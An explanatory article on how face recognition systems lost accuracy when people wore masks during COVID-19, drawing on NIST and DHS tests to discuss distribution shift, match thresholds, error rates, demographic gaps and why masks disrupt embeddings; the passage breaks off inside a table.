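# How face recognition was retrained for masks, and the limits of machine adaptation to distribution shift

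## What is distribution shift, and how does face recognition work?

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of photographs of faces, usually to decide whether two of them show the same person. People use it to unlock their phones, airports use it to check passports and board passengers, and police forces use it to search collections of photographs. Current systems rely on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a network means fitting its parameters to example data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A large shift occurred in 2020, when people began wearing masks because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The networks had been trained mostly on bare faces, and many systems began to reject people they would have accepted a few months earlier.

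### From the camera to the decision

When a traveller wearing a mask walks up to an automated border gate, the gate reads a photograph of her whole face from the chip in her passport, and a camera takes a new one. Specialists call the stored photograph the reference and the new one the probe. The gate has to decide whether the two show the same person. *CipherFace* (2025), a paper on running face recognition over encrypted data, divides the work into four stages: detection, alignment, representation and verification.

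In detection, software searches the picture for a face and cuts out the region around it. If it finds no face, the later stages have nothing to work on. *CipherFace* cites research that attributes up to 42% of a system's overall performance to detection and another 6% to alignment. A mask can cause problems even at the detection stage, because it hides the mouth and most of the nose.

Alignment corrects for how a person stands in front of the camera. The software locates landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, then rotates and scales the image so that they fall at standard coordinates. When a mask covers half the landmarks, the software has to estimate their positions from the visible ones.

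The network then converts the aligned image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the face. The list is long (4,096 numbers for VGG-Face, an older and widely used network), and a single number usually doesn't correspond to a feature a person would recognize, such as the width of the nose. The system compares faces by measuring how close their embeddings are to each other.

To measure that closeness, most systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in a space of many dimensions:

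s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Some systems compute a distance instead, so a small number means a good match. Comparing embeddings takes far less time than computing them. With VGG-Face, *CipherFace* measured about 1.2 seconds a run for everything up to the embedding, and more than 800 comparisons a second. Operators therefore like to compute the embeddings of stored photographs in advance.

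Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold that the operator has set in advance. If the score reaches the threshold, the gate opens; otherwise, the traveller goes to an officer. In a system from before the pandemic, no step detects that she is wearing a mask. The system computes the embedding from the pixels of the mask along with those of her eyes and forehead, then produces a score as usual.

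### One reference or many

The gate performs verification, a one-to-one check. The traveller claims an identity by presenting her passport, and the system tests that claim against one reference. Identification is a one-to-many search, in which the system compares the probe with a gallery of enrolled people. In the procedure described in *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022), the system finds the highest similarity score in the gallery and returns that person's identity if the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it returns "not recognized". That second outcome is necessary when the person at the camera may not be in the gallery, which *Deep Face Recognition* (2018), an earlier survey, calls open-set identification.

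Airports use both. In late 2018 the United States began a pilot in which a camera at the aircraft door replaces the boarding pass and the system searches the photographs of everyone expected on the flight. The UK government has planned trials of border gates where passengers don't present a passport, according to *About Face*, a 2025 article from ILPA, the association of British immigration lawyers. These gates presumably have to search a gallery too, since there is no passport photo to compare with the passenger's face.

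Searching a gallery is harder than checking a face against one photograph, because every additional photograph is another chance of a false match. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) simulated boarding with 420 travellers per flight. They set the threshold so that only about one in 3,333 searches by people who were not in the gallery would return any match. If every comparison carried the same small, independent risk, this would require a false match rate of about one in 1.4 million per comparison, or one in 140 million for a checkpoint with 42,000 people in the gallery. Meeting the stricter limit requires a higher threshold, which makes the system miss more of the people who are in the gallery. Grother and colleagues found that error rates in the larger gallery were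 often three times those in the smaller one, though still below 1% for some algorithms.

### Two errors and one threshold

A verification system can fail in two ways. It can reject the rightful holder of the passport, or it can accept somebody else. For a threshold T, the two error rates are:

FNMR(T) = same-person comparisons that score below T ÷ all same-person comparisons

FMR(T) = different-person comparisons that score T or higher ÷ all different-person comparisons

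FNMR stands for false non-match rate and FMR for false match rate. Writers on airports often call these the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate. Each rate has its own denominator, so a system can have an excellent FMR and a terrible FNMR at the same time. For example, a gate that never opens has an FMR of zero and an FNMR of 100%.

An operator cannot lower both error rates by moving the threshold, as some invented scores show. Suppose that ten same-person comparisons score 0.38, 0.47, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.79, 0.83 and 0.90. Of ten different-person comparisons, eight score below 0.35 and the other two score 0.42 and 0.52. With the threshold at 0.50, the system wrongly rejects two same-person pairs and wrongly accepts one different-person pair. Raising the threshold to 0.60 eliminates the wrong acceptance but increases the wrong rejections to three. Lowering it to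 0.40 reduces the wrong rejections to one but increases the wrong acceptances to two. Improving both rates together requires a better network that places the two groups of scores further apart.

Choosing the threshold therefore means deciding which mistake is worse. A false match at the aircraft door may let someone board illicitly. A false non-match leads to a second attempt or a manual check, and the US National Academies note in a discussion of airport systems that too high a threshold can slow processing. Border authorities usually set a very small false match rate first and accept the resulting FNMR. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), the first NIST study of masks, used a threshold that falsely matched one in 100,000 impostor comparisons of unmasked photographs. To find such a threshold, testers sort a very large number of scores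 from different-person comparisons and pick the score that only one in 100,000 exceeds. The default in NIST's current one-to-one test is stricter, at one in a million, according to *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a March 2026 article in the trade publication Biometric Update.

How well such a threshold works depends on the photographs used to set it. *The Effect of Wearing a Mask on Face Recognition Performance* (2020) compared masked probes with unmasked references on three systems, and found that same-person scores dropped sharply towards the range of different-person scores, which hardly changed. If every same-person score in the invented example falls by 0.15 and the other scores stay the same, the system at the old threshold of 0.50 rejects four rightful holders instead of two, and accepts the same number of impostors. Similarly, in tests of real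 systems by Ngan and colleagues, the FNMR of the most accurate algorithms rose from about 0.3% to about 5%.

### Strangers are normal, masks were not

Developers train a face recognition network on photographs labelled with the identity of the person in each. Training adjusts the parameters until the embeddings of photographs of one person are close together and far from those of other people. The traveller at the gate is almost certainly not in the training photographs, and she does not need to be, as long as the network's measure of likeness also works for new faces. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs has the same two categories in use as in training, whereas a face recognition system has to handle new people all day.

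Researchers can test for this by evaluating a system on new people as well as new photographs. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, fits translations between the embeddings of different networks on 70% of the identities in a dataset and evaluates them on the other 30%. A good result therefore cannot come from memorising particular faces. But the new people in such a test usually come from the same dataset, photographed with the same kind of camera and dressed in similar ways, so a system can score well and still be unprepared for people wearing masks.

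Once the developer has released the network, its parameters normally stay fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual model as "frozen after deployment", and Ngan and colleagues ran every algorithm in their study as a black box with fixed parameters and no learning from the test data. One reason to keep the parameters fixed is that the operator has calibrated the threshold to one network's scores, and a changed network can give the same two photographs a different score. Another is that embeddings stored from an old network are generally not comparable with those from a new one unless somebody fits a translation or recomputes the gallery. Improvements therefore tend to arrive as new versions, and the parameters don't change in between, even if millions of masked travellers pass the camera. Grother and colleagues advise buyers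 to write such renewals into their contracts.

### Distribution shift

In verification, the input x is a pair of photographs, and the right answer y is either "same person" or "different people". The training data come from a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and answer. The data in deployment come from a joint distribution Q(x, y). Distribution shift means that P and Q differ.

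They can differ in several ways, and one can separate these by splitting the joint distribution into factors, as *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) does:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y) is how common each answer is. P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer.

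Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes (Q(x) ≠ P(x)), but the right answer for a given input does not (Q(y | x) = P(y | x)). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat looks very little like a photograph of a cat, but "cat" is still the right answer.

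In label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, so Q(y) differs from P(y), but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same, so Q(x | y) = P(x | y). The textbook's example is diagnosis from symptoms. Influenza produces much the same cough in July as in January, but in January far more of the coughing patients have it. At a border gate, the equivalent would be a rise in the share of impostors. FNMR and FMR at a given threshold would not change, because FNMR is a rate among genuine travellers only and FMR is a rate among impostors only, but more impostors would get through.

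In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, so Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x). In the pure case, the distribution of inputs stays the same, so Q(x) = P(x). For example, Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so a translation program trained on one region's usage will produce the wrong word in another.

Under this scheme, masks are roughly a covariate shift, because they changed the pictures but not whether two pictures show the same person. The change can also be described as a shift between sub-populations, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* treats as a mixture whose proportions move. Some people, such as surgeons, wore masks before 2020, but masked faces made up a tiny share of the photographs at airports until that share suddenly became very large.

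Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, distinguish all of these shifts from semantic shift, in which the deployed model encounters classes that were absent from training. This is a serious problem for an ordinary classifier, which has no output for a new class. Every person newly enrolled in a face recognition system is in effect a new class, but the system largely avoids the problem by comparing embeddings.

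Distribution shifts also differ in speed. Camera lenses wear gradually and the news changes a little each day, so a developer can keep up with small updates. Dive into Deep Learning describes such slow change as the usual case. Masks arrived within months. That shift was more like another of the textbook's anecdotes, in which a face detector did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups where the face filled the whole image, because the training set had none.

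### Possible responses

An operator or developer who notices a shift has several options:

- Reset the threshold: accept lower scores and leave the network alone.
- Fine-tune: start from the existing parameters and train a little further on new data, such as photographs of masked faces.
- Retrain: train the model anew on a changed dataset that includes the new kind of input.
- Learn continually: keep updating one model on a sequence of labelled datasets as they arrive, without starting over.
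- Adapt at test time: let the deployed model adjust itself by means of the unlabelled inputs that it receives.
- Supply examples in the prompt: show a language model a few solved cases as part of its input and leave its parameters unchanged.

Resetting the threshold takes the least work, and an operator can do it in an afternoon. *Data-specific Adaptive Threshold for Face Recognition and Authentication* (2018) gives each enrolled person their own threshold. But no threshold can cleanly separate genuine pairs from impostor pairs when the network gives them similar scores. In the invented example with masks, the threshold must be 0.40 to bring false rejections back to two in ten, and the system then accepts two impostor pairs, up from one before.

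The options that change the network differ mostly in what data they need. Fine-tuning and retraining for face recognition normally require photographs with known identities. So does standard continual learning, in which, as Maharana and colleagues explain, the developer may also make several passes over the data and replay stored examples from earlier. Test-time adaptation has no correct answers to learn from. It typically gets one pass over each batch and derives its training signal from the model's own output, for example by making the predictions more confident. Often it changes only a small part of the model, such as the layers that rescale signals inside the network. Correct answers are also missing at a real border, because when a gate rejects a masked traveller, the system receives no information about whether the rejection was wrong unless an officer checks her passport and somebody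 feeds the result back.

An ordinary face verification network turns an image into an embedding, so it has no direct counterpart to examples in a prompt. The closest equivalent is probably enrolling more reference photographs of each person, which also leaves the parameters unchanged. This works well for bare faces. In simulations by Grother and colleagues, the most accurate algorithm boarded 428 of 567 flights without missing anybody when it had one photograph per traveller, and 545 when it had an average of six. Adding masked reference photographs may not help in the same way with masked travellers, because *Masked Face Recognition* (2021) found that same-person scores in most cases fell slightly further when both photographs showed a mask than when only the probe did.

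## How much accuracy did masks cost?

In July 2020, Ngan and colleagues published what seems to have been the first large, independent measurement of how masks affected existing systems. They tested 89 algorithms that companies and a few universities had submitted to NIST between April 2019 and mid-March 2020. None of the developers had expected NIST to run their software on masked faces. The loss of accuracy varied widely between algorithms. With the same mask, one algorithm went from rejecting about 4 genuine travellers in 1,000 to rejecting 24, while a typical one went from 10 to 430.

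### Masks drawn on border photographs

The team didn't have time to photograph many people in masks, so it drew masks on pictures the US government already had. The references were about 1 million photographs from applications for immigration benefits. Immigration offices had taken them with proper lighting and a white background. The probes were 5.2 million webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States, and their quality is much worse. An attendant has to point the camera in a hurry, people tilt their heads, and a bright background sometimes leaves the face too dark.

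The team placed the masks using Dlib, an open-source toolkit that finds 68 landmarks on a face. A program then painted a solid-colour shape over the lower part of each probe. Wide masks spanned the full width of the face, while round ones looked more like an N95 respirator. Low masks stopped below the nose, medium masks covered it in the typical way, and high masks reached almost to the eyes. Wide masks came in light blue and black, and round masks only in light blue, which made nine variants across the three heights. The team left the reference photos unmasked, as a passport photograph would be.

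Drawing masks onto existing photos isolates the mask's effect. If an algorithm accepts the original photo and rejects the masked version, the mask must be responsible. The change is a nearly pure covariate shift. The team also kept each algorithm's threshold where it had set it for bare faces, at an FMR of one in 100,000, as would have happened at a gate whose operator had changed nothing since 2019.

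### The best algorithms and the rest

FNMR among the most accurate algorithms rose from about 0.3% to about 5% with the highest mask, which hides around 70% of the face. An FNMR of 5% is impressive with so little of the face visible. However, the team tested only some of the algorithms on high masks, and only two of those stayed below 5% with the wide light-blue version. The next best rejected 7.6% of genuine travellers.

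A buyer also wouldn't have picked these two from the results for bare faces. NtechLab's entry was the most accurate without masks but rejected 11.3% under the high mask. Paravision's ranked only 31st without masks and second with them. The table gives the FNMR of five of the algorithms that Ngan and colleagues tested. The masks are wide and light blue unless the heading gives another shape or colour.

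| Developer | No mask | Low | Medium | High | Medium, round | Medium, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Paravision | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| NtechLab | 0.3% | 1.8% | 6.4% | 11.3% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| Neurotechnology | 1.0% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 44.6% | 18.3% | 48.9% |
| Idemia | 1.1% | 20.5% | 64.7% | 69.7% | 43.9% | 74.0% |

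Without masks, all five algorithms look like good products, and the difference between 0.4% and 1.1% might not matter much to an airport. With masks, Deepglint's would still be usable at a gate, but Idemia's would turn away most of the people in the queue. Other algorithms also did badly with masks. Of the 38 with an FNMR below 1% on bare faces, half rejected more than 20% of genuine travellers in the medium wide light-blue mask.

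NIST reported in its news release that the top algorithms failed about 5% of the time, and many otherwise competent ones failed 20% to 50% of the time. The release's opening paragraph combines these findings, stating that "even the best" of the 89 algorithms had error rates between 5% and 50%, which wrongly suggests that the best algorithm might fail half the time. Some algorithms also fell outside that range. Idemia's error rate was well above 50%, and Deepglint's was below 5% even under the high mask.

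NIST later gave a lower figure for its best case, which adds to the confusion. In conference slides from October, *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) reported that a "noteworthy" algorithm rose from 0.4% to 2.4%, and a "typical" one from 1% to 43%. Both algorithms dated from before the pandemic, so the lower figure doesn't reflect an improvement since July. The slides use the medium mask, whereas the 5% in the July report is for the high one. The noteworthy algorithm is almost certainly Deepglint's, whose figures match.

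The slides also include an estimate that masks set face recognition back by two to three years, alongside a chart of five developers' error rates since 2018, with and without masks. The chart includes algorithms from after March 2020, so the estimate doesn't describe pre-pandemic software alone. It is also hard to reconcile with a typical product suddenly failing 43% of the time.

### False matches and second attempts

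In most cases, Ngan and colleagues found that masks made an impostor slightly less likely to pass as the holder of an unmasked photograph. The FMR usually fell by less than a factor of two. An operator could therefore have lowered the threshold a little without letting in more impostors than before, so the FNMR figures at a fixed threshold somewhat overstate the unavoidable loss. But the fall in FMR is small next to a rise in FNMR from 1% to 43%. Part of the fall also comes from the way the team scored failures. When an algorithm couldn't process a photograph, the team gave the comparison a low similarity score, which counts as a correct rejection if the person is an impostor.

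Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt, the usual remedy for a false rejection, may not work with masks. A second photograph helps if the first had a bad angle or poor light, but the mask is still there, so an algorithm that failed because of it may well fail again. The published error rates are per comparison, so they don't show how many travellers would eventually have got through.

### Nose, shape and colour

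How far the mask covered the nose made a large difference. For the median algorithm, FNMR rose by a factor of about 10 with the low mask, 25 with the medium one and 36 with the high one. Although people aren't supposed to wear masks in the low position, the team tested it because an operator could ask travellers to pull their masks below the nose briefly for the photo. For Neurotechnology's algorithm, this would have cut the FNMR from 34.5% to 7.9%. But even with the whole nose visible, most algorithms did far worse than on a bare face.

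Wide masks led to roughly twice as many false rejections as round ones, which leave more of the cheeks visible. For the medium light-blue masks, the median ratio was 1.7. Round masks helped some of the weaker algorithms more in relative terms, but these still failed often, with Idemia's failing more than four times in ten.

Most algorithms made more errors with black masks than with light-blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues couldn't explain why. The difference was tiny for Deepglint's algorithm and large for Neurotechnology's, whose error rate rose from 34.5% with light blue to 48.9% with black. The error rate of an algorithm from Dahua instead fell from 17.8% to 11.9%. In the October slides, Ngan and colleagues added red and white masks and concluded that lighter colours generally gave better accuracy.

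Dahua's result is probably explained by how often its algorithm failed to produce an embedding, which NIST calls a template. This can happen because the software finds no face or because it skips a face with too little information. On samples of 10,000 images per mask, Dahua's algorithm produced no template for 12.6% of the pictures with medium wide light-blue masks and 5.7% of those with black ones. That gap of about seven percentage points is large enough to account for the whole difference in its false rejections.

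These failures to produce a template count as false rejections in the FNMR, so two algorithms with similarly poor results can fail for different reasons. An algorithm from Samsung S1 rejected 94.6% of genuine travellers under the medium wide light-blue mask, mostly because it produced no template for about 93% of the pictures. Idemia's algorithm failed to produce a template for only 0.7%, so nearly all of its 64.7% false rejection rate came from embeddings that were too far apart. Template failures also made up about half of Deepglint's much smaller error rate.

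A low rate of template failures doesn't necessarily mean that an algorithm is accurate, though. Several algorithms produced a template from every masked picture and still rejected a quarter or more of the travellers. The software may also select part of a picture that isn't a face and compute a template from that. NIST would count this as a success at the template stage, and the error would show up only later, as a low score.

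### What a drawn mask leaves out

All of these numbers come from photographs of bare faces onto which a program painted coloured shapes as masks. Real masks crease, slip and carry patterns or company logos. They can also affect how the camera takes the photograph, which painted masks cannot do. Ngan and colleagues point out that many cameras adjust their exposure automatically. A dark mask reflects little light, so the camera may compensate and overexpose the eyes, which are the most useful part of the face still visible. A white mask may have the opposite effect. Some cameras also use face detection to focus, so a mask could cause a blurred picture.

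*Masked Face Recognition*, by Naser Damer and colleagues, tested how much this matters. The researchers asked 48 people to record themselves at home with a webcam on three different days, with and without a mask of their choice. They then used NIST's method to draw masks on the unmasked pictures and compared the results for three well-known academic networks (ArcFace, SphereFace and VGGFace) and a commercial product from Neurotechnology.

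They measured the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where FNMR and FMR are the same. Without masks, ArcFace and the commercial product made no errors. Their equal error rates rose to 2.8% and 1.0% with real masks on the probes, and to 1.2% and 0.6% with drawn masks. VGGFace's rate was 18.9% with real masks and 7.7% with drawn ones, while SphereFace's was almost the same with both. By this measure, NIST's drawn masks tend to understate how much accuracy is lost with real ones.

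The pattern isn't uniform. When the researchers allowed ArcFace no more than one false match in a thousand, it rejected 4.3% of genuine pairs with real masks and 5.5% with drawn ones. The face detector that the academic systems shared also failed slightly more often with drawn masks (5.1%) than with real ones (4.4%). Some of the difference between real and drawn masks could also come from lighting, because half of the pictures with real masks came from sessions in which participants had switched on the lights, while the researchers drew masks only on pictures taken in daylight alone.

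Fu, Kirchbuchner and Damer (2021), in *The Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Face Image Quality*, avoided this by leaving out the pictures taken with the lights on. They used the same 48 people, but ran four programs that estimate how useful a photograph will be for face recognition instead of comparing faces. All four gave lower scores to people in real masks, and drawn masks caused a similar decline. Strong reflections of light also lowered the scores noticeably, which fits the worry about cameras.

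With only 48 people, neither experiment can provide a reliable correction factor for NIST's results, for which Ngan and colleagues used 3.2 million same-person comparisons and 200 million impostor comparisons. The small experiments are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

Comparing error rates between tests also requires care. Neurotechnology's product had an equal error rate of 1.0% with real masks, while an algorithm from the same company rejected 34.5% of travellers in NIST's test with drawn masks. This doesn't mean that real masks are easier, because much of the gap must come from the threshold. Researchers find an equal error rate by choosing the threshold after people have put their masks on, and here they accepted about one impostor in a hundred. NIST fixed its threshold beforehand and accepted one in 100,000. The software versions may also differ, and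 the border photographs were probably harder.

### Real masks in front of real cameras

In the autumn of 2020, the Science and Technology Directorate of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS S&T) ran a larger test with real masks at the Maryland Test Facility. The test was part of the Biometric Technology Rally, an annual event at the facility in which volunteers use commercial face recognition systems in a mock airport. Over ten days, 582 people from 60 countries took part. The directorate combined six camera systems with ten matching algorithms, for a total of 60 configurations.

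Conference slides from DHS S&T (2020) also describe a more controlled set of 5,820 frontal photographs of the volunteers, taken against a grey background. Two devices photographed each person without a mask, in a black surgical mask, a blue surgical mask, a white KN95 and their own mask. The camera systems in the mock airport contributed about 7,000 more images, with and without people's own masks.

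The department announced the first results in January 2021, and the Federal Laboratory Consortium summarised them in *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers up to 96%* (2021). Without masks, the median system correctly identified about 93% of volunteers, and the best identified close to 100%. With masks, the median fell to about 77% and the best to about 96%. The worst result was low even without masks, at 11%, and fell to 4% with them, according to *Speed Read*, the newsletter of the biometrics industry association IBIA.

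These figures can't be compared directly with NIST's to show that masks did less harm in real life, because the two tests measured different things. The median share of volunteers whom the systems failed to identify slightly more than tripled, from 7% to 23%, whereas NIST's median algorithm got 25 times worse with a medium mask.

The rally's organisers had challenged the industry to bring new algorithms that could identify people in masks, according to IDEMIA, one of the participants. The company also claims it had the best accuracy in the event, both with and without masks, only months after NIST published poor results for its older algorithm. The median of 77% therefore already reflects some adaptation to masks, and algorithms from 2019 would probably have scored lower.

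The rally's figures also include camera failures, where a system never took a usable picture of a volunteer. These would count as failures at an airport too. NIST used existing pictures, so its figures exclude them. Camera failures also occur without masks, which raises the starting error and makes the relative increase look smaller. They may even have caused more of the rally's errors than matching did. At the following year's rally, which again paid special attention to masks, three quarters of all errors arose while taking the photograph and only a quarter in matching it, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. That figure covers all errors, however, and the proportions in 2020 may have been different.

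### Unequal losses

The rally also provided evidence on whether masks affected some groups more than others, a question Ngan and colleagues had postponed. Yevgeniy Sirotin, the test facility's technical director, presented the results at a conference in 2021, and AFCEA reported them in *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021). The department expected a system to photograph and match at least 95% of people. Without masks, 32 of the 60 systems met this standard for white volunteers and 22 met it for volunteers who identified as Black or African American. With masks, some systems still met it for white volunteers and for other groups, but none did for Black volunteers.

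Failures in both matching and photography contributed to the loss of accuracy. With masks, the system more often failed to take a picture at all, and these failures disproportionately affected Black volunteers. The camera's software has to detect a face before it takes a picture, and Sirotin suspected that masks interfere with the local contrasts it relies on, especially when a bright white mask sits against darker skin. His colleague Arun Vemury, who directed the department's biometrics centre, demonstrated the general problem on a video call by slowly covering his face with a sheet of paper until the software stopped detecting a person and replaced him with the virtual background.

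Counting the systems above and below 95% doesn't show how large the gap between groups was. The best system's overall success rate with masks was about 96%, so a modest difference between groups would be enough to put one of them below 95%. The groups were also fairly small. In a group of 150 people, three more failures would lower the success rate by two percentage points. Still, the systems had already done worse for Black volunteers without masks, and Sirotin said the errors "did not increase equally" when people put masks on. An airport that looked only at the overall rate would have missed the difference.

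### At the airport

Test results are much easier to find than figures from working gates. In 2020, border authorities dealt with the problem by having people take their masks off. That December, when Vemury announced the first stage of the rally in the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS-MdTF event focuses on facial recognition of mask-wearing pandemic travelers*, he said that having travellers remove their masks and put them back on was "not an ideal solution". When the results came out a month later, he said they could help staff, who would "no longer have to ask all travelers to remove masks".

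With this workaround, the algorithm processes bare faces like those it was trained on, so its error rate returns to normal. But people in the queue have to uncover their faces in a crowded hall during a pandemic, which increases the risk of infection for them and for the officer standing next to them. The United States was also extending face recognition at its borders at the time. VentureBeat's *The U.S. Department of Homeland Security tested technology* notes that Simplified Arrival, a programme that checks arriving passengers by their faces, had just expanded to airports in Las Vegas and San Francisco.

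Three days after NIST's news release, the World Privacy Forum (2020), a privacy research group, objected to the workaround on principle, arguing that nobody should have to risk their health by taking off a mask for a face recognition system. A possible compromise, based on NIST's low mask, is for travellers to uncover only the nose for a few seconds. That would have left about 8 false rejections per 1,000 travellers with Deepglint's algorithm, twice as many as on bare faces, and 205 with Idemia's.

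## Why did a mask break the match?

A mask can disrupt three stages of the comparison. The software may fail to find the face, align it badly, or compute an embedding too far from the one for the same person's unmasked photograph. The third problem reduced accuracy most in many of the algorithms NIST tested, including some that were very accurate on unmasked faces.

### Finding and aligning the face

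Masks make faces harder to detect, and lighting can add to the problem. In *The Effect of Wearing a Mask on Face Recognition Performance*, a pilot study with 24 people, the detector used by two academic networks found every unmasked face. It missed 3.8% of masked faces in daylight and 5.8% after participants switched on the lights, probably because of new reflections and shadows.

Alignment errors are harder to count. If the software puts the corners of the mouth in the wrong place on the mask, it may rotate or scale the picture wrongly, moving the eyes away from their usual coordinates. The network still produces an embedding, but a poor one. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, NIST's second study of masks, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) warn that patterned masks might cause more of these errors than the plain painted ones they used. They also point out that a human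 analyst can correct the position of a face before the software compares it, but an unattended gate has no analyst.

Much can go wrong even after the software has found the face. In the pilot study, ArcFace and SphereFace used the same face detector and alignment. Masks raised ArcFace's equal error rate from zero to 4.4% and SphereFace's from 0.2% to 10.9%, so the difference between the two must come from the networks themselves.

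The other comparison is between two versions of Idemia's algorithm, from October 2019 and July 2020. In the tests by Ngan and colleagues, the two versions failed to produce a template equally often for each kind of light-blue mask, which suggests that the company had not changed its face detector. But the older version rejected 64.7% of genuine travellers in the medium mask, and the newer one rejected 5.4%. Almost all of the improvement must have come from the stages after detection.

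### Missing information and unused information

A mask moves the embedding for two reasons. First, it hides identifying information, since NIST's highest mask covers around 70% of the face. Second, the network may make poor use of the part still visible, because its training photographs rarely required it to recognise anyone by the eyes and forehead alone.

NIST's results put a rough limit on how much of the failure missing information can explain. Every algorithm received the same pictures. If any algorithm accepts a genuine traveller at a threshold that admits only one impostor in 100,000, her picture almost certainly contains enough information to identify her. Deepglint's algorithm rejected 2.4% of genuine travellers in the medium mask, while Idemia's older algorithm rejected 64.7%. Missing information can therefore explain at most about 2.4 of those 64.7 percentage points. The rest must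 come from the way Idemia's algorithm processed the pictures.

Masks do hide some identifying information, though. Ngan and colleagues found that every algorithm submitted after mid-March 2020 still rejected more genuine travellers with masks than without. People also make mistakes with masked faces. For *Masked Face Recognition*, 12 people with experience in developing biometric systems rated pairs of photographs of strangers on a scale from 0 (certainly different people) to 10 (certainly the same person). They made no errors on bare faces. With a mask on the probe, their equal error rate was 2.6% when the researchers cropped the pictures tightly, and 0.3% with a slightly wider crop that showed more of the hair. Hair is not much help in matching someone to an eight-year-old passport photo, so the tight crop is probably the better guide to how much the masked face itself reveals.

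*Exploring Complementarity and Explainability in CNNs for Periocular Verification Across Acquisition Distances* (2025) describes the area around the eyes, called the periocular region, as a robust way to identify people when a camera can't capture the whole face. But the use of neural networks for this task remains limited, partly because no large datasets exist for it. Several research groups have instead reused networks trained on whole faces or on pictures of everyday objects. The information around the eyes was available in 2020, but developers had done much less to train networks on it than on whole faces.

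### Which parts of the face the networks use

Researchers can study this with saliency maps, which colour each part of a photograph by its influence on the similarity score. They often make a map by covering random parts of the photograph many times and recording how the score changes. To check the map, they hide the regions it marks as important, one after another, and measure how quickly the score falls.

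*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) found that the most important regions are typically the nose and the eyes. When the researchers hid these regions in pictures of two different people, the similarity score dropped sharply. A mask worn normally covers the nose, which fits NIST's finding that masks worn below the nose did much less harm.

The network can't simply leave out the nose once it has computed the embedding. *Explainable Face Recognition* (2020) traced saliency through the layers of one network. Maps from the middle layers showed separate parts such as the eyes, nose and mouth, while maps from layers near the embedding covered the eyes and nose as a single region. This suggests that the embedding mixes information from both, so a mask over the nose can also disturb the numbers that depend on the eyes.

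Even so, networks can recognise some masked faces by the eyes. In examples from *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023), a network matched people in masks through the eye region and people in sunglasses through the nose and mouth. *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023) found much the same, but its maps also marked the mask as a region where the two pictures differed. So besides hiding evidence of a match, the mask added evidence against one. These examples are successful matches with slightly reduced scores, so they can't show directly what happened when a match was rejected.

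### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose an embedding has only five numbers. Two depend on the eyes and forehead, two on the nose and mouth, and one on whether there is a mask. (Real embeddings don't divide so neatly.) Anna's bare face gives (2, 0, 3, 0, 0). When she puts on a mask, the numbers for her nose and mouth fall to zero and the last one rises, giving (2, 0, 0, 0, 3). Ben has different eyes, and his masked face gives (0, 2, 0, 0, 3).

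Each of these lists has a length of √13, so the cosine similarity of Anna's two pictures is (2 × 2) / 13 = 0.31. At a threshold of 0.50, the system rejects her. If Anna and Ben both wear masks, their eyes add nothing to the score but the masks add 3 × 3, so the similarity is 9 / 13 = 0.69 and the system accepts Ben as Anna.

Now take a second network that relies more on the eyes and responds less to the mask. Anna's bare face gives (3, 0, 2, 0, 0), her masked face (3, 0, 0, 0, 2) and Ben's masked face (0, 3, 0, 0, 2). The photographs are the same, but every decision at the 0.50 threshold is now correct:

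| Comparison | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Anna bare, Anna masked | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Anna bare, Ben masked | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anna masked, Anna masked | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anna masked, Ben masked | 0.69 | 0.31 |

### When both photographs show a mask

NIST found both effects in real algorithms. With a mask on the probe only, the false match rate usually fell by less than a factor of two. For the November report, Ngan and colleagues also painted masks on the reference photographs, to imitate an airport that photographs masked passengers at check-in and compares them with new masked pictures at later checkpoints. Many algorithms then rejected fewer genuine travellers than when only the probe had a mask, but at the same threshold, most had a false match rate 10 to 100 times higher. With that increase, a system set to accept one impostor in 100,000 would accept between one in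 10,000 and one in 1,000.

*Masked Face Recognition*, the paper with the 12 human judges, shows the same mechanism with real masks. The table gives the average similarity scores for the paper's four systems. The systems use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| System | Same person: no masks | Same person: probe masked | Same person: both masked | Different people: no masks | Different people: probe masked | Different people: both masked |
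|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology | 112.3 | 67.3 | 102.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
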